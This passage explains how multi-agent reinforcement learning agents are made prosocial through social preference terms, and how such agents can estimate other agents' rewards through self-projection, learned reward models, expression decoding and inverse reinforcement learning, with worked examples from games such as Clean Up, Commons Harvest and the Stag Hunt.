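# Prosocial Learning Agents That Must Estimate Other Agents' Rewards

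## Social preferences in learning agents and the rewards they need

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's actions affect what the others observe and the rewards they receive.

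Agents that each pursue only their own return often end up worse off than they could be. One remedy is to make them prosocial by adding a term to each agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. Researchers call this term a social preference, and most take its form from economics or social psychology. To compute it, an agent needs to know how the others are doing, and in most experiments the simulator provides their true rewards. An agent working with unfamiliar agents would rarely have access to these rewards and would need to estimate them.

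The usual formal setting is the Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each of $N$ agents, a set of actions, an observation function that gives the agent's (often partial) view of the state, and a reward function. A transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all agents' actions. With no team reward, each agent $i$ tries to maximise its own expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t]$, where $r_i^t$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

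Some Markov games are social dilemmas. In the simplest kind, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (sucker). The game is a dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if defection is attractive because of greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs such as $R=3$, $S=0$, $T=4$, $P=1$, has both, while the Stag Hunt has only fear.

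Real cooperation usually takes more than one move, so Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the same inequalities to whole policies. They sorted policies into cooperative and defecting ones, played them against each other, and entered the long-run returns in the two-by-two table. If the returns from some starting state satisfy the inequalities, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. An agent in such a game has to learn both whether to cooperate and how to do so over many steps.

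### Three games

Three sequential social dilemmas recur in this research, and Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use all of them.

Escape Room is the smallest game. At every step, each of $N$ agents chooses to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least half the agents (rounded up) pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there earns 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. With five agents, the best result is for three to pull and two to leave, which gives the group $20 - 3 = 17$. A selfish learner never pulls, since pulling lowers its own reward and benefits only other agents, so the group earns nothing. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game with a slightly harsher rule, under which any agent that changes position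 loses 1 when too few agents pull.

Clean Up takes place on a grid with an orchard and a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and past a certain level none grow. An agent can clear waste, but cleaning gives no reward and takes it away from the orchard, so each agent would rather eat while another cleans. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the standard group has five agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), who designed the game, start each episode with the river already too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent gets a reward until someone cleans.

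Commons Harvest requires restraint instead of labour. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and eaten apples are more likely to regrow when more apples are nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the probability of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Agents also carry a beam that subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the user's. Mohamed and colleagues use seven agents and 1,000 steps.

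The game is derived from the one in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps and carried no fine. The twelve selfish learners in that game first got better at finding apples, then became so good at it that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. Harvests later recovered because agents learned to remove one another from play, so fewer of them were eating at any one time.

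### The formulas

In a game played over many steps, a single reward says little about who is ahead. One agent may have eaten an apple just now and another a moment ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent $j$ a reward trace, a running sum in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t .$$

$\lambda$ sets how fast past rewards fade from the trace. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would still count for about 0.35 of its original reward. The trace resets to zero at the start of each episode. The agent learns from $u_i^t = r_i^t + F_i$, its own reward plus a social term computed from the traces. Mohamed and colleagues compare the following three social terms, where $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average trace of the agents other than $i$, $w$ is a weight, and the time index is dropped.

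Shared reward adds the others' average:

$$F_i = w\,\bar e_{-i}.$$

Social value orientation mixes one's own trace with the others' in a ratio set by an angle $\phi$:

$$F_i = w\,(\cos\phi\; e_i + \sin\phi\;\bar e_{-i}).$$

At $\phi = 0$ the others drop out, and at 45 degrees both sides count equally.

Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, penalises gaps:

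$$F_i = -\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ applies to being behind another agent and $\beta$ to being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them loosely to envy and guilt.

In an example with three agents, agent $i$ has a trace of 10 and the other two have traces of 4 and 12, so the others' mean is 8. Shared reward gives $8w$. Social value orientation at 45 degrees gives $0.707 \times (10 + 8)w$, or about $12.7w$. For inequity aversion, agent $i$ is 2 behind one agent and 6 ahead of the other, and dividing each gap by $N-1=2$ gives $-(\alpha + 3\beta)$.

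An older form of the orientation formula, from *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), computes the angle whose tangent is $\bar e_{-i}/e_i$ and subtracts a penalty proportional to its distance from the agent's target angle. In the example the observed angle is 38.7 degrees, so an agent with a target of 45 degrees is penalized for a gap of 6.3 degrees. If everybody's trace doubled, this penalty would stay the same, while the cosine-and-sine term would double. The older form is a preference about how reward is divided, while the newer one also favors larger rewards, so results for "social value orientation" in one paper may not carry over to another.

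All three formulas use the others' true rewards in the same place, the last term of the trace, $r_j^t$. Agent $i$ already has the other inputs, which are its own rewards, the weights and the fading rate. Shared reward and social value orientation use only the average of the others' traces, so a group total would be enough, but inequity aversion needs each agent's trace separately. If the two others had traces of 8 and 8 instead of 4 and 12, the shared reward and social value orientation terms would stay the same because the mean is the same, but the inequity term would shrink from $-(\alpha+3\beta)$ to $-2\beta$.

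Hughes and colleagues state the assumption openly: their agents may observe the smoothed reward of every player at every step.

### What agents achieved with true rewards

When agents have this access, social preferences change what groups learn, though the effect depends heavily on the game. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents. In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead led two of the five to clean large amounts of waste and raised the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns, well above that of selfish learners. Aversion to being behind did not help there, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

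In Commons Harvest the pattern reversed. Aversion to being ahead helped a little, but aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, and they learned to harvest less, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the social term, so that the penalty for a gap came some time after the gap opened, and the benefit disappeared. Their explanation is that the social term acts as an early warning by immediately penalising behaviour whose real damage comes much later, when a learner would struggle to trace it to its cause. If that is right, an agent that works from estimates needs them promptly as well as accurately.

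Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied an easier problem. In a Stag Hunt, two players can hunt together for a high payoff or forage alone for a safe one, and a player who hunts alone takes a loss. Both hunting is an equilibrium, so a player who trusts its partner to hunt has no reason to forage. Suppose joint hunting pays 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays $-3$. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability of at least 0.8. If the player instead weighs its partner's reward equally with its own, hunting alone and foraging while the partner hunts are both worth $-1$, the average of $-3$ and 1. The threshold falls to 0.4, and the players are much more likely to learn to hunt together.

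Peysakhovich and Lerer proved the general version for two players. Making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the players learn to hunt together. If one player is prosocial enough, they learn to do so from any intermediate starting beliefs, even if the other player is not prosocial. A designer who cares only about one agent's payoff may therefore do best by making that agent prosocial.

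Prosociality improved coordination less reliably in larger groups. With five players in a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre could shift the group towards hunting, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's payoff, coordination stayed poor even when every agent was prosocial.

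McKee and colleagues asked whether all agents in a population should have the same social preference. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or a patchier version of Commons Harvest. In some populations, all agents had the same target angle, from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 (caring only about others). In the others, the agents' angles varied around a mean. In the table, equality ranges from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all agents receive the same amount.

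| Population | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists produced a lot of reward but divided it unevenly. Every agent wanted the reward to go to someone else, but some agent still had to collect it, and a few specialised in doing so. Mixed populations mostly avoided this problem, and their median return was higher in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up).

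It is less clear how much of that comes from diversity itself. The experiments included no uniform population at 75 degrees to compare with the mixed one, so a milder average preference could account for part of the difference. Among mixed populations with a high mean angle, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median return in Harvest. The corresponding effect in Clean Up was not statistically significant.

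Newer work still relies on access to other agents' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), a conference-format paper posted in 2026, combines concern for others' rewards with a preference for equality in a single function. The function takes the agents' returns as inputs, which include future rewards, whereas the trace uses past ones. In a hard two-agent version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, both agents became cleaners in nine out of ten runs, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse agents. But calculating the returns requires the other agents' rewards, which the paper assumes each agent knows.

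### Estimating and caring

Mohamed and colleagues separate working out how another agent is faring from giving that any weight, two tasks that a true-reward agent combines. They take the distinction from psychology, which calls the first cognitive empathy and the second motivational empathy. The formulas above deal only with motivational empathy. "Caring" here means only that a number about another agent enters the quantity that training maximises, however that number is obtained. An agent with perfect estimates is still selfish if its weight is zero, and one with a large weight may work hard for a neighbour that needs no help if its estimates are bad.

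In a simulation, the first task is trivial because one program computes every agent's reward and can share it with the others. Outside simulations, a reward is internal to the agent that receives it. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. People also can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Hughes and colleagues raise privacy as a further obstacle. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) criticizes inequity aversion and social value orientation for requiring global access to rewards, and proposes using feedback from an agent's local surroundings instead.

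A designer could train an agent in simulation, using the other agents' true rewards, and then deploy a policy that acts on observations alone. This helps if the simulated agents' rewards match those of the real ones. To ensure that they match, the designer has to write reward functions for agents built by others, or for people, which means estimating their rewards before training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment has to estimate those rewards itself.

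An agent can often observe that a neighbour walks to the orchard, eats an apple or gets hit by a beam, but it needs a further assumption to infer the neighbour's reward from this behaviour. With self-projection, the observer assumes that the other agent would receive the reward the observer would receive in its place. With inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes that the other agent's choices reflect that agent's rewards in some known way. Either assumption can be wrong. Knowing the true rewards doesn't fully protect an agent from exploitation either, since Hughes and colleagues found that their "guilty" agents had exact information about everybody's rewards and were still quite exploitable.

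## Estimating another agent's reward from one's own

An agent always has its own experience as a source of information about rewards. If it has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it can infer that a neighbour also receives 1 whenever it sees the neighbour eat one. This is called self-projection, and the estimated amount is the inferred reward. Some philosophers and psychologists think people understand one another in a similar way, by imagining themselves in the other person's situation, a view called simulation theory.

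### What self-projection assumes

Mohamed and colleagues set out when such an estimate can match the true reward. Suppose that a single function $R$ determines every agent's reward from its transition, meaning its observation, its action and its next observation:

$$r_j^t = R(o_j^t,\, a_j^t,\, o_j^{t+1}) \quad \text{for every agent } j.$$

An observer that learns $R$ from its own transitions can estimate a neighbour's reward by applying $R$ to the neighbour's transitions. This works if both agents earn reward from the same events, the neighbour's transitions show those events, and the observer has been through similar transitions. Each observation must also be centred on the agent whose transition it records, so that an apple one step ahead looks the same wherever that agent is.

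Agents often earn reward from different events. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not reward a cat. Two people may also disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. Bussmann and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to work better for physical harm, which is bad for most agents with bodies, than for rewards tied to a particular task. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) adapts self-projection to agents with different goals by transforming what the other agent sees, so that the observer treats the other agent's liquorice, for example, as its own chocolate.

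Even when the rewards are the same, the observer may not be able to see what causes them. Suppose half the apples in an orchard are sweet and give a reward of 2, the other half are sour and give 0, and they all look alike. A model that fits the average will predict 1 for every apple. Its estimate of a neighbour's total will be about right after many apples, but it will be wrong about each one. If the reward comes from something outside the transition, such as a later payment from the agent's owner, the model has no information from which to predict it.

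The observer also needs relevant experience. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent can also walk into a vat, where it stays trapped until the episode ends. They included this rule so that the agent could learn from experience how bad it is to be trapped. An agent that had never been trapped would still produce an estimate for a trapped person's situation, since a neural network gives an output for any input, but the estimate could be far off.

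### Empathic DQN

Bussmann and colleagues wanted an agent to avoid harming bystanders that its reward function leaves out. Their algorithm, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a method that trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Empathic DQN trains two such networks. $Q$ estimates the agent's own return in the usual way, while $Q_{\text{emp}}$ also takes account of the other agent and chooses the actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

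1. It takes the action with the highest $Q_{\text{emp}}$, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.
2. It observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It computes the ordinary target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and adjusts $Q$ towards it.
4. It constructs a swapped state $\tilde{s}'$, in which it and the other agent have changed places.
5. It applies its own $Q$ to the swapped state and takes the highest value as an estimate of how well the other agent can expect to do.
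6. It combines the two values with a selfishness weight $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$y_{\text{emp}} = k\,y + (1-k)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}',a').$$

7. It adjusts $Q_{\text{emp}}$ towards this combined target.

This is an ordinary DQN when $k=1$, while at $k=0$ the agent considers only the estimate for the other agent. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, each step gives the robot a reward of 1, and one action leads to a state worth 8 to the robot, where the cat's position is worth 2. A second action leads to a state where these values are 7 and 6. The robot's own targets are $8.2$ and $7.3$, so a selfish robot prefers the first action. At $k=0.5$ the combined targets are $5.0$ and $6.35$, so the robot prefers the second.

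The estimate in step 5 is a value, not a reward. It measures how good the other agent's situation is and leaves out the reward that agent has just received. It also assumes that the other agent will act as well as the observer would in its place. In both experiments below, the other agent moves at random, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays operational, for up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right beforehand harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode, while harm to the cat removes the cat from the room. The reward function has no penalty for harming the cat, and a selfish robot benefits from doing so because the cat is the only danger.

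Robots with lower selfishness weights harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time during training, since the cat remained a threat, but they eventually learned to survive without harming it. An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm, but its designer had to anticipate the problem, whereas the empathic robot could generalise from collisions in which the cat had harmed it.

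The second experiment has a robot, a human and nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller of the two total rewards, divided by the combined total. If the robot collected six batteries (worth 4.5) and the human three (worth 2.7), equality would be $5.4/7.2 = 0.75$. Equality was highest at a selfishness weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1.0 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it collected fewer than the human.

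Both experiments satisfy the assumptions of self-projection by design. A collision harms the robot and the cat in the same way, batteries lose value at the same rate for the robot and the human, and the state includes how many batteries each has collected. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to act on projected values, but the experiments don't test how accurate those values are when agents differ.

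Swapping the robot with the cat also required information that the robot didn't have. The robot sees only a five-by-five area around itself, but the program generated the area it would see from the cat's position, even when the cat was out of view. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this requires omniscience. They also wrote the swapping procedure by hand and gave the robot a way to identify the other agent. Empathic DQN doesn't need the other agent's reward, but it needs other information that a deployed robot would usually lack.

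An agent could instead learn to construct the other agent's view. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), Kong, Huang and colleagues train a network that takes an agent's own local observation and another player's identity, and estimates what that player sees. A second network, trained on the agent's own rewards, predicts the player's action from this estimate. Training adjusts the estimate so that the predicted actions match the player's real ones, while keeping it close to the agent's own observation. The method is used to predict actions, not rewards, and it can still only estimate what lies outside the agent's view. It resembles the approach in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where an agent uses its own policy to infer which hidden goal best explains another agent's actions.

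Tong and colleagues later tested Empathic DQN in their vat world, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step and gets nothing for a rescue. It did well when the trapped person was near the shortest route to the goal, but poorly when a rescue required a detour. This may be because $Q_{\text{emp}}$ in the update rule covers the other agent's situation only one step after the action. Smashing a nearby vat improves that situation immediately, but walking towards a distant vat doesn't, so the agent gets no credit for the steps that would make the rescue possible.

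Tong and colleagues instead add concern for the other agent to the reward, which lets ordinary learning pass credit back to those earlier steps. They also stop using the agent's own task to value the other's situation. Their agent generates $K$ random reward functions and uses its own experience to learn a value function $Q_m$ for each. Its concern for another agent in state $s^{\text{other}}$ is

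$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\left[Q_m(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_m(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\right],$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. A trapped agent can collect little under almost any reward function, so freeing it raises the average whatever its goal is.

With this term, the agent rescued the person in over 99% of episodes in all four layouts that had someone to rescue. However, the method favors outcomes in which the other agent could do more, which may differ from what that agent wants. Rescues alone are also weak evidence of an agent's motives. In one layout, an ordinary DQN trained without any concern for others rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes because the vat was in its way.

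### A learned model of one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues avoid the swapped state by giving each agent the others' actual observations. During training, every agent receives everyone's transitions but only its own rewards. Other multi-agent training methods already share observations and actions this way. After training, each policy acts on its own observation alone. Outside the simulator, an agent that had to keep learning among strangers would still need to reconstruct what they see.

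Let $\tau_j^t$ stand for agent $j$'s transition at step $t$. Agent $i$ trains a neural network $f_i$ to predict its own reward from its own transitions, by minimising the squared error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_i^t - f_i(\tau_i^t)\right)^2\right].$$

It then applies the same network to the transitions of every other agent $j$:

$$\hat r_{ij}^t = f_i(\tau_j^t).$$

The inferred reward $\hat r_{ij}^t$ replaces the true reward $r_j^t$ in agent $i$'s reward trace for $j$, and the formula for the social preference stays the same. Unlike Empathic DQN, the model estimates what the other agent has just received, which is what the trace takes as input. It also doesn't assume that the other agent acts sensibly, so a neighbour that reaches an apple by accident gets the same inferred reward as one that planned its route.

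An agent can lose the ability to estimate rewards it rarely receives. In Clean Up, an agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its recent transitions contain no apple rewards. As training continues on those transitions, the network can forget the reward for eating an apple. The agent would then underestimate its apple-eating neighbours' rewards. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own transitions with nonzero rewards and keeps training on random samples from this store. The store can preserve only what the agent has experienced at least once. In Escape Room, an agent that has never stood at an open door has no example of the reward of 10 for standing there, and may estimate a neighbour's reward there as zero.

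The model's predictions are also close to random at the start of training, so Mohamed and colleagues switch off the social preference for the first 20,000 environment steps. This warm-up is 4% of training in Escape Room and 0.4% in the other two games. After it ends, the agent treats the estimates as fixed numbers when it updates its policy. Otherwise, training could increase the agent's social reward by raising the network's estimates of the others' rewards instead of by changing the agent's behaviour.

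In Clean Up, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Estimation was harder in Commons Harvest, where each observation is a 73-by-73 image. A separate image network learned too slowly from the few rewarded transitions, so Mohamed and colleagues attached a small reward predictor to features that the policy had already learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. The large beam penalty added to the difficulty. If a model predicts zero when a beam reduces its target's reward by 50, the squared error is 2,500, compared with 1 for failing to predict the reward from an apple, so training concentrates on the beam.

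The method also needs much more computation in large groups. Every agent applies its own reward model to every other agent's transition, so each step takes $N(N-1)$ evaluations, which grows roughly with the square of the group size. That is 20 evaluations for five agents, 132 for twelve (the largest group that Mohamed and colleagues trained) and 9,900 for a hundred. If every agent ran on its own hardware, each would perform only $N-1$ evaluations per step, but a simulation has to perform them all.

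Even with imperfect estimates, agents learned to cooperate in all three games.

### Reading outward signs of an inner state

A reward model has little evidence to use when a reward depends on the other agent's internal state, such as hunger. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studies agents that infer a partner's internal state from its outward expression. Each agent tries to keep its energy near a set point. Its drive $D$ measures how far its energy is from that point, and its reward is proportional to the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. An observer that knows a partner's energy and has the same drive function can therefore calculate the partner's reward.

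The first game has two agents and is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. The Possessor has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

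Yoshida and Man varied whether the Possessor could perceive the Partner's energy and whether it had a stake in it. To create a stake, they added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}.$$

The reward is the fall in drive, so the Possessor now gains whenever the Partner's condition improves, which makes this a kind of shared reward. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, so feeding a hungry Partner reduces the combined drive by about 1.5. When the Possessor is hungry, eating the food itself reduces the combined drive by about 2.9, so it still has reason to feed itself first.

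In these first experiments, the simulator supplied the Partner's true state. A Possessor that could perceive the Partner's energy but had no stake in it rarely passed food, and its episodes stayed as short as those of a Possessor with neither perception nor stake. A Possessor with only a stake learned to keep both agents fed by passing food often and indiscriminately. One that could also perceive the Partner's energy kept both fed more selectively, passing food when the Partner needed it.

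Perception alone unsurprisingly had no effect here, because passing food never improves the Possessor's own energy, so knowing that the Partner is hungry gives it no reason to help. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two games with movement. In the first, the Possessor had to carry food from one end of a five-cell corridor to a Partner trapped at the other. In the second, both agents moved freely, but an agent with very low energy couldn't move until its partner fed it.

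They then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's state. Instead, each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed random neural network computed from the agent's energy. Both agents had the same network, much as animals of one species may show hunger in similar ways. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. This is also self-projection, but here the Possessor projects how its inner state relates to both expression and reward.

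The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor game, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. When the Possessor could perceive the Partner's condition, it received either the Partner's expression or the decoded energy. Its stake, if it had one, always used the decoder.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives expression, no stake | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
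| Perceives decoded energy, no stake | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Stake, no perception | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Stake, perceives expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Stake, perceives decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this game, and an agent dies when it reaches $-1$. A Partner that started at zero and never ate would last about 333 steps, so survival without a stake was about what one would expect if the Possessor barely helped. With a stake and a trained decoder, the pair survived six to eight times as long, so an estimate of the Partner's state was good enough to support helping.

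The results for untrained decoders are harder to explain. A random decoder should give the Possessor little idea of how the Partner is doing, yet the pair still survived much longer than without a stake. Without perception, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap, so the benefit of training is uncertain in that condition. Yoshida and Man didn't see untrained decoders help in the simpler food-sharing game, and suggest that the difference may be related to energy being a continuous quantity in the corridor. Feeding the Partner may lower the estimated drive under some random decoders but not others. This would fit the wide variation between runs, but they didn't test it.

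The shared expression network also makes the task easier, because a decoder trained on one agent could misread another that expressed hunger differently. Even with a shared network, a Possessor that always kept itself fed would have few examples of its own expression when starving, which is the expression it most needs to recognise in the Partner.

Other work also finds that agents with information about a partner don't help it unless they have some stake in how it is doing. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found that agents that could predict their opponent but gave its payoffs no weight did not start cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested a planning agent that evaluates actions only by their predicted effect on its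 own internal state. Access to the partner's state did not change the agent's behaviour. When the partner's distress also affected the agent's own state, the agent fetched food, carried it and passed it on. It stopped helping when Sanyal removed this link or shuffled the signal from the partner. Even with the link intact, agents that used up energy faster did not always save their partners.

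## Inferring another agent's reward from its behaviour

The reward model that Mohamed and colleagues use is of little help when a neighbour earns reward from different events than the observer does, but the observer can still learn from the neighbour's behaviour. A neighbour that crosses the orchard for a red apple and walks past the green ones probably gets more reward from red apples, whatever the observer gets from either. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make this kind of inference by searching for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

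### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

More than one reward function usually fits the observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons. A reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The observed behaviour may also not include the situations in which two candidate reward functions would lead to different choices. In the 2024 version of their EMOTE paper, Senadeera and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks from A to B, which may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A.

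Constant rewards still cause problems in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints to exclude them, then picks the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately bad policy by the widest margin.

Rewards can also shift in time without affecting behaviour. Suppose a neighbour walks from its home through a field to an orchard, where it earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the trip is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Now suppose the neighbour instead earns 4.5 for entering the field and 5 for entering the orchard, loses 5 if it turns back from the field, and loses 0.5 for each step it waits there. The trip is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, and walking back and forth between home and field gains nothing. In general, one can choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and add $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$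 to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the example, $h$ is 5 in the field and 0 elsewhere. This method, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best.

The ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is often harmless, because all the candidate rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, an observer that only wants to copy the neighbour's route can use either version of the rewards above. The second version would mislead an observer that wants to know whether the neighbour is better off, because it includes a gain when the neighbour has only reached the field.

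An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. Many methods assume that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\, Q(s,a))$, where $Q$ is the return it expects and $\eta$ sets how consistently it picks the best action. How often the agent chooses an inferior action then indicates how much worse that action is. Under a similar assumption, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant by watching the agent pursue it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

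An observer can't work out some rewards from behaviour, however many agents it watches. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for environments with variables that the agents can't influence. If rain makes a neighbour worse off and the neighbour can do nothing about it, the neighbour's actions won't show how much it minds the rain, even though an agent that cares about the neighbour would want to know.

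### Games add a second ambiguity

In a game, a player's best action depends on what the other players do. Methods for inferring rewards in games therefore usually assume that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that observing one equilibrium reveals little about the players' rewards. An observer who sees two players in a Stag Hunt always hunt together can conclude that each does at least as well by hunting as by foraging when the other hunts. The observer learns nothing about the rewards for joint foraging, because it never happens. One reward function in the paper fits this behaviour but gives each player −10 for joint foraging, although foraging is the safe choice in a real Stag Hunt.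 An observer with that estimate would think the players were doing very badly whenever both foraged.

Occasional mistakes help here too. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows the exponential rule above, given how the others play. But a player's choices depend on its reward averaged over the others' actions, and an observer can generally recover only this average. Suppose a player's partner hunts 80% of the time, and the player's choices imply that hunting is worth 2 more than foraging on average. Hunting might be worth 2.5 more when the partner hunts and make no difference otherwise, since $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$. Or it might be worth 3 more when the partner hunts and 2 less when it doesn't, since $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2$. With a new partner that hunts half the time, the averages would be 1.25 and 0.5, so watching the player with both partners would distinguish these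 two possibilities.

Freihaut and Ramponi also find that the number of observations their method needs grows exponentially with the number of players.

### The sympathy framework

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used inverse reinforcement learning to avoid the assumption in Empathic DQN that the other agent values what the learner values. Their learner shares an environment with one other agent, which follows a fixed policy. The learner sees the other agent's states and actions but not its rewards. It assumes that both agents' rewards are weighted sums of the same events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and estimates the other agent's weights in two steps:

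1. It trains a neural network to predict the other agent's actions. The network gives each action a score, and the learner treats the scores as the other agent's values, $\hat Q(s,a)$.
2. It works out the rewards that would produce those values, $\hat r = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, and fits the weights to them.

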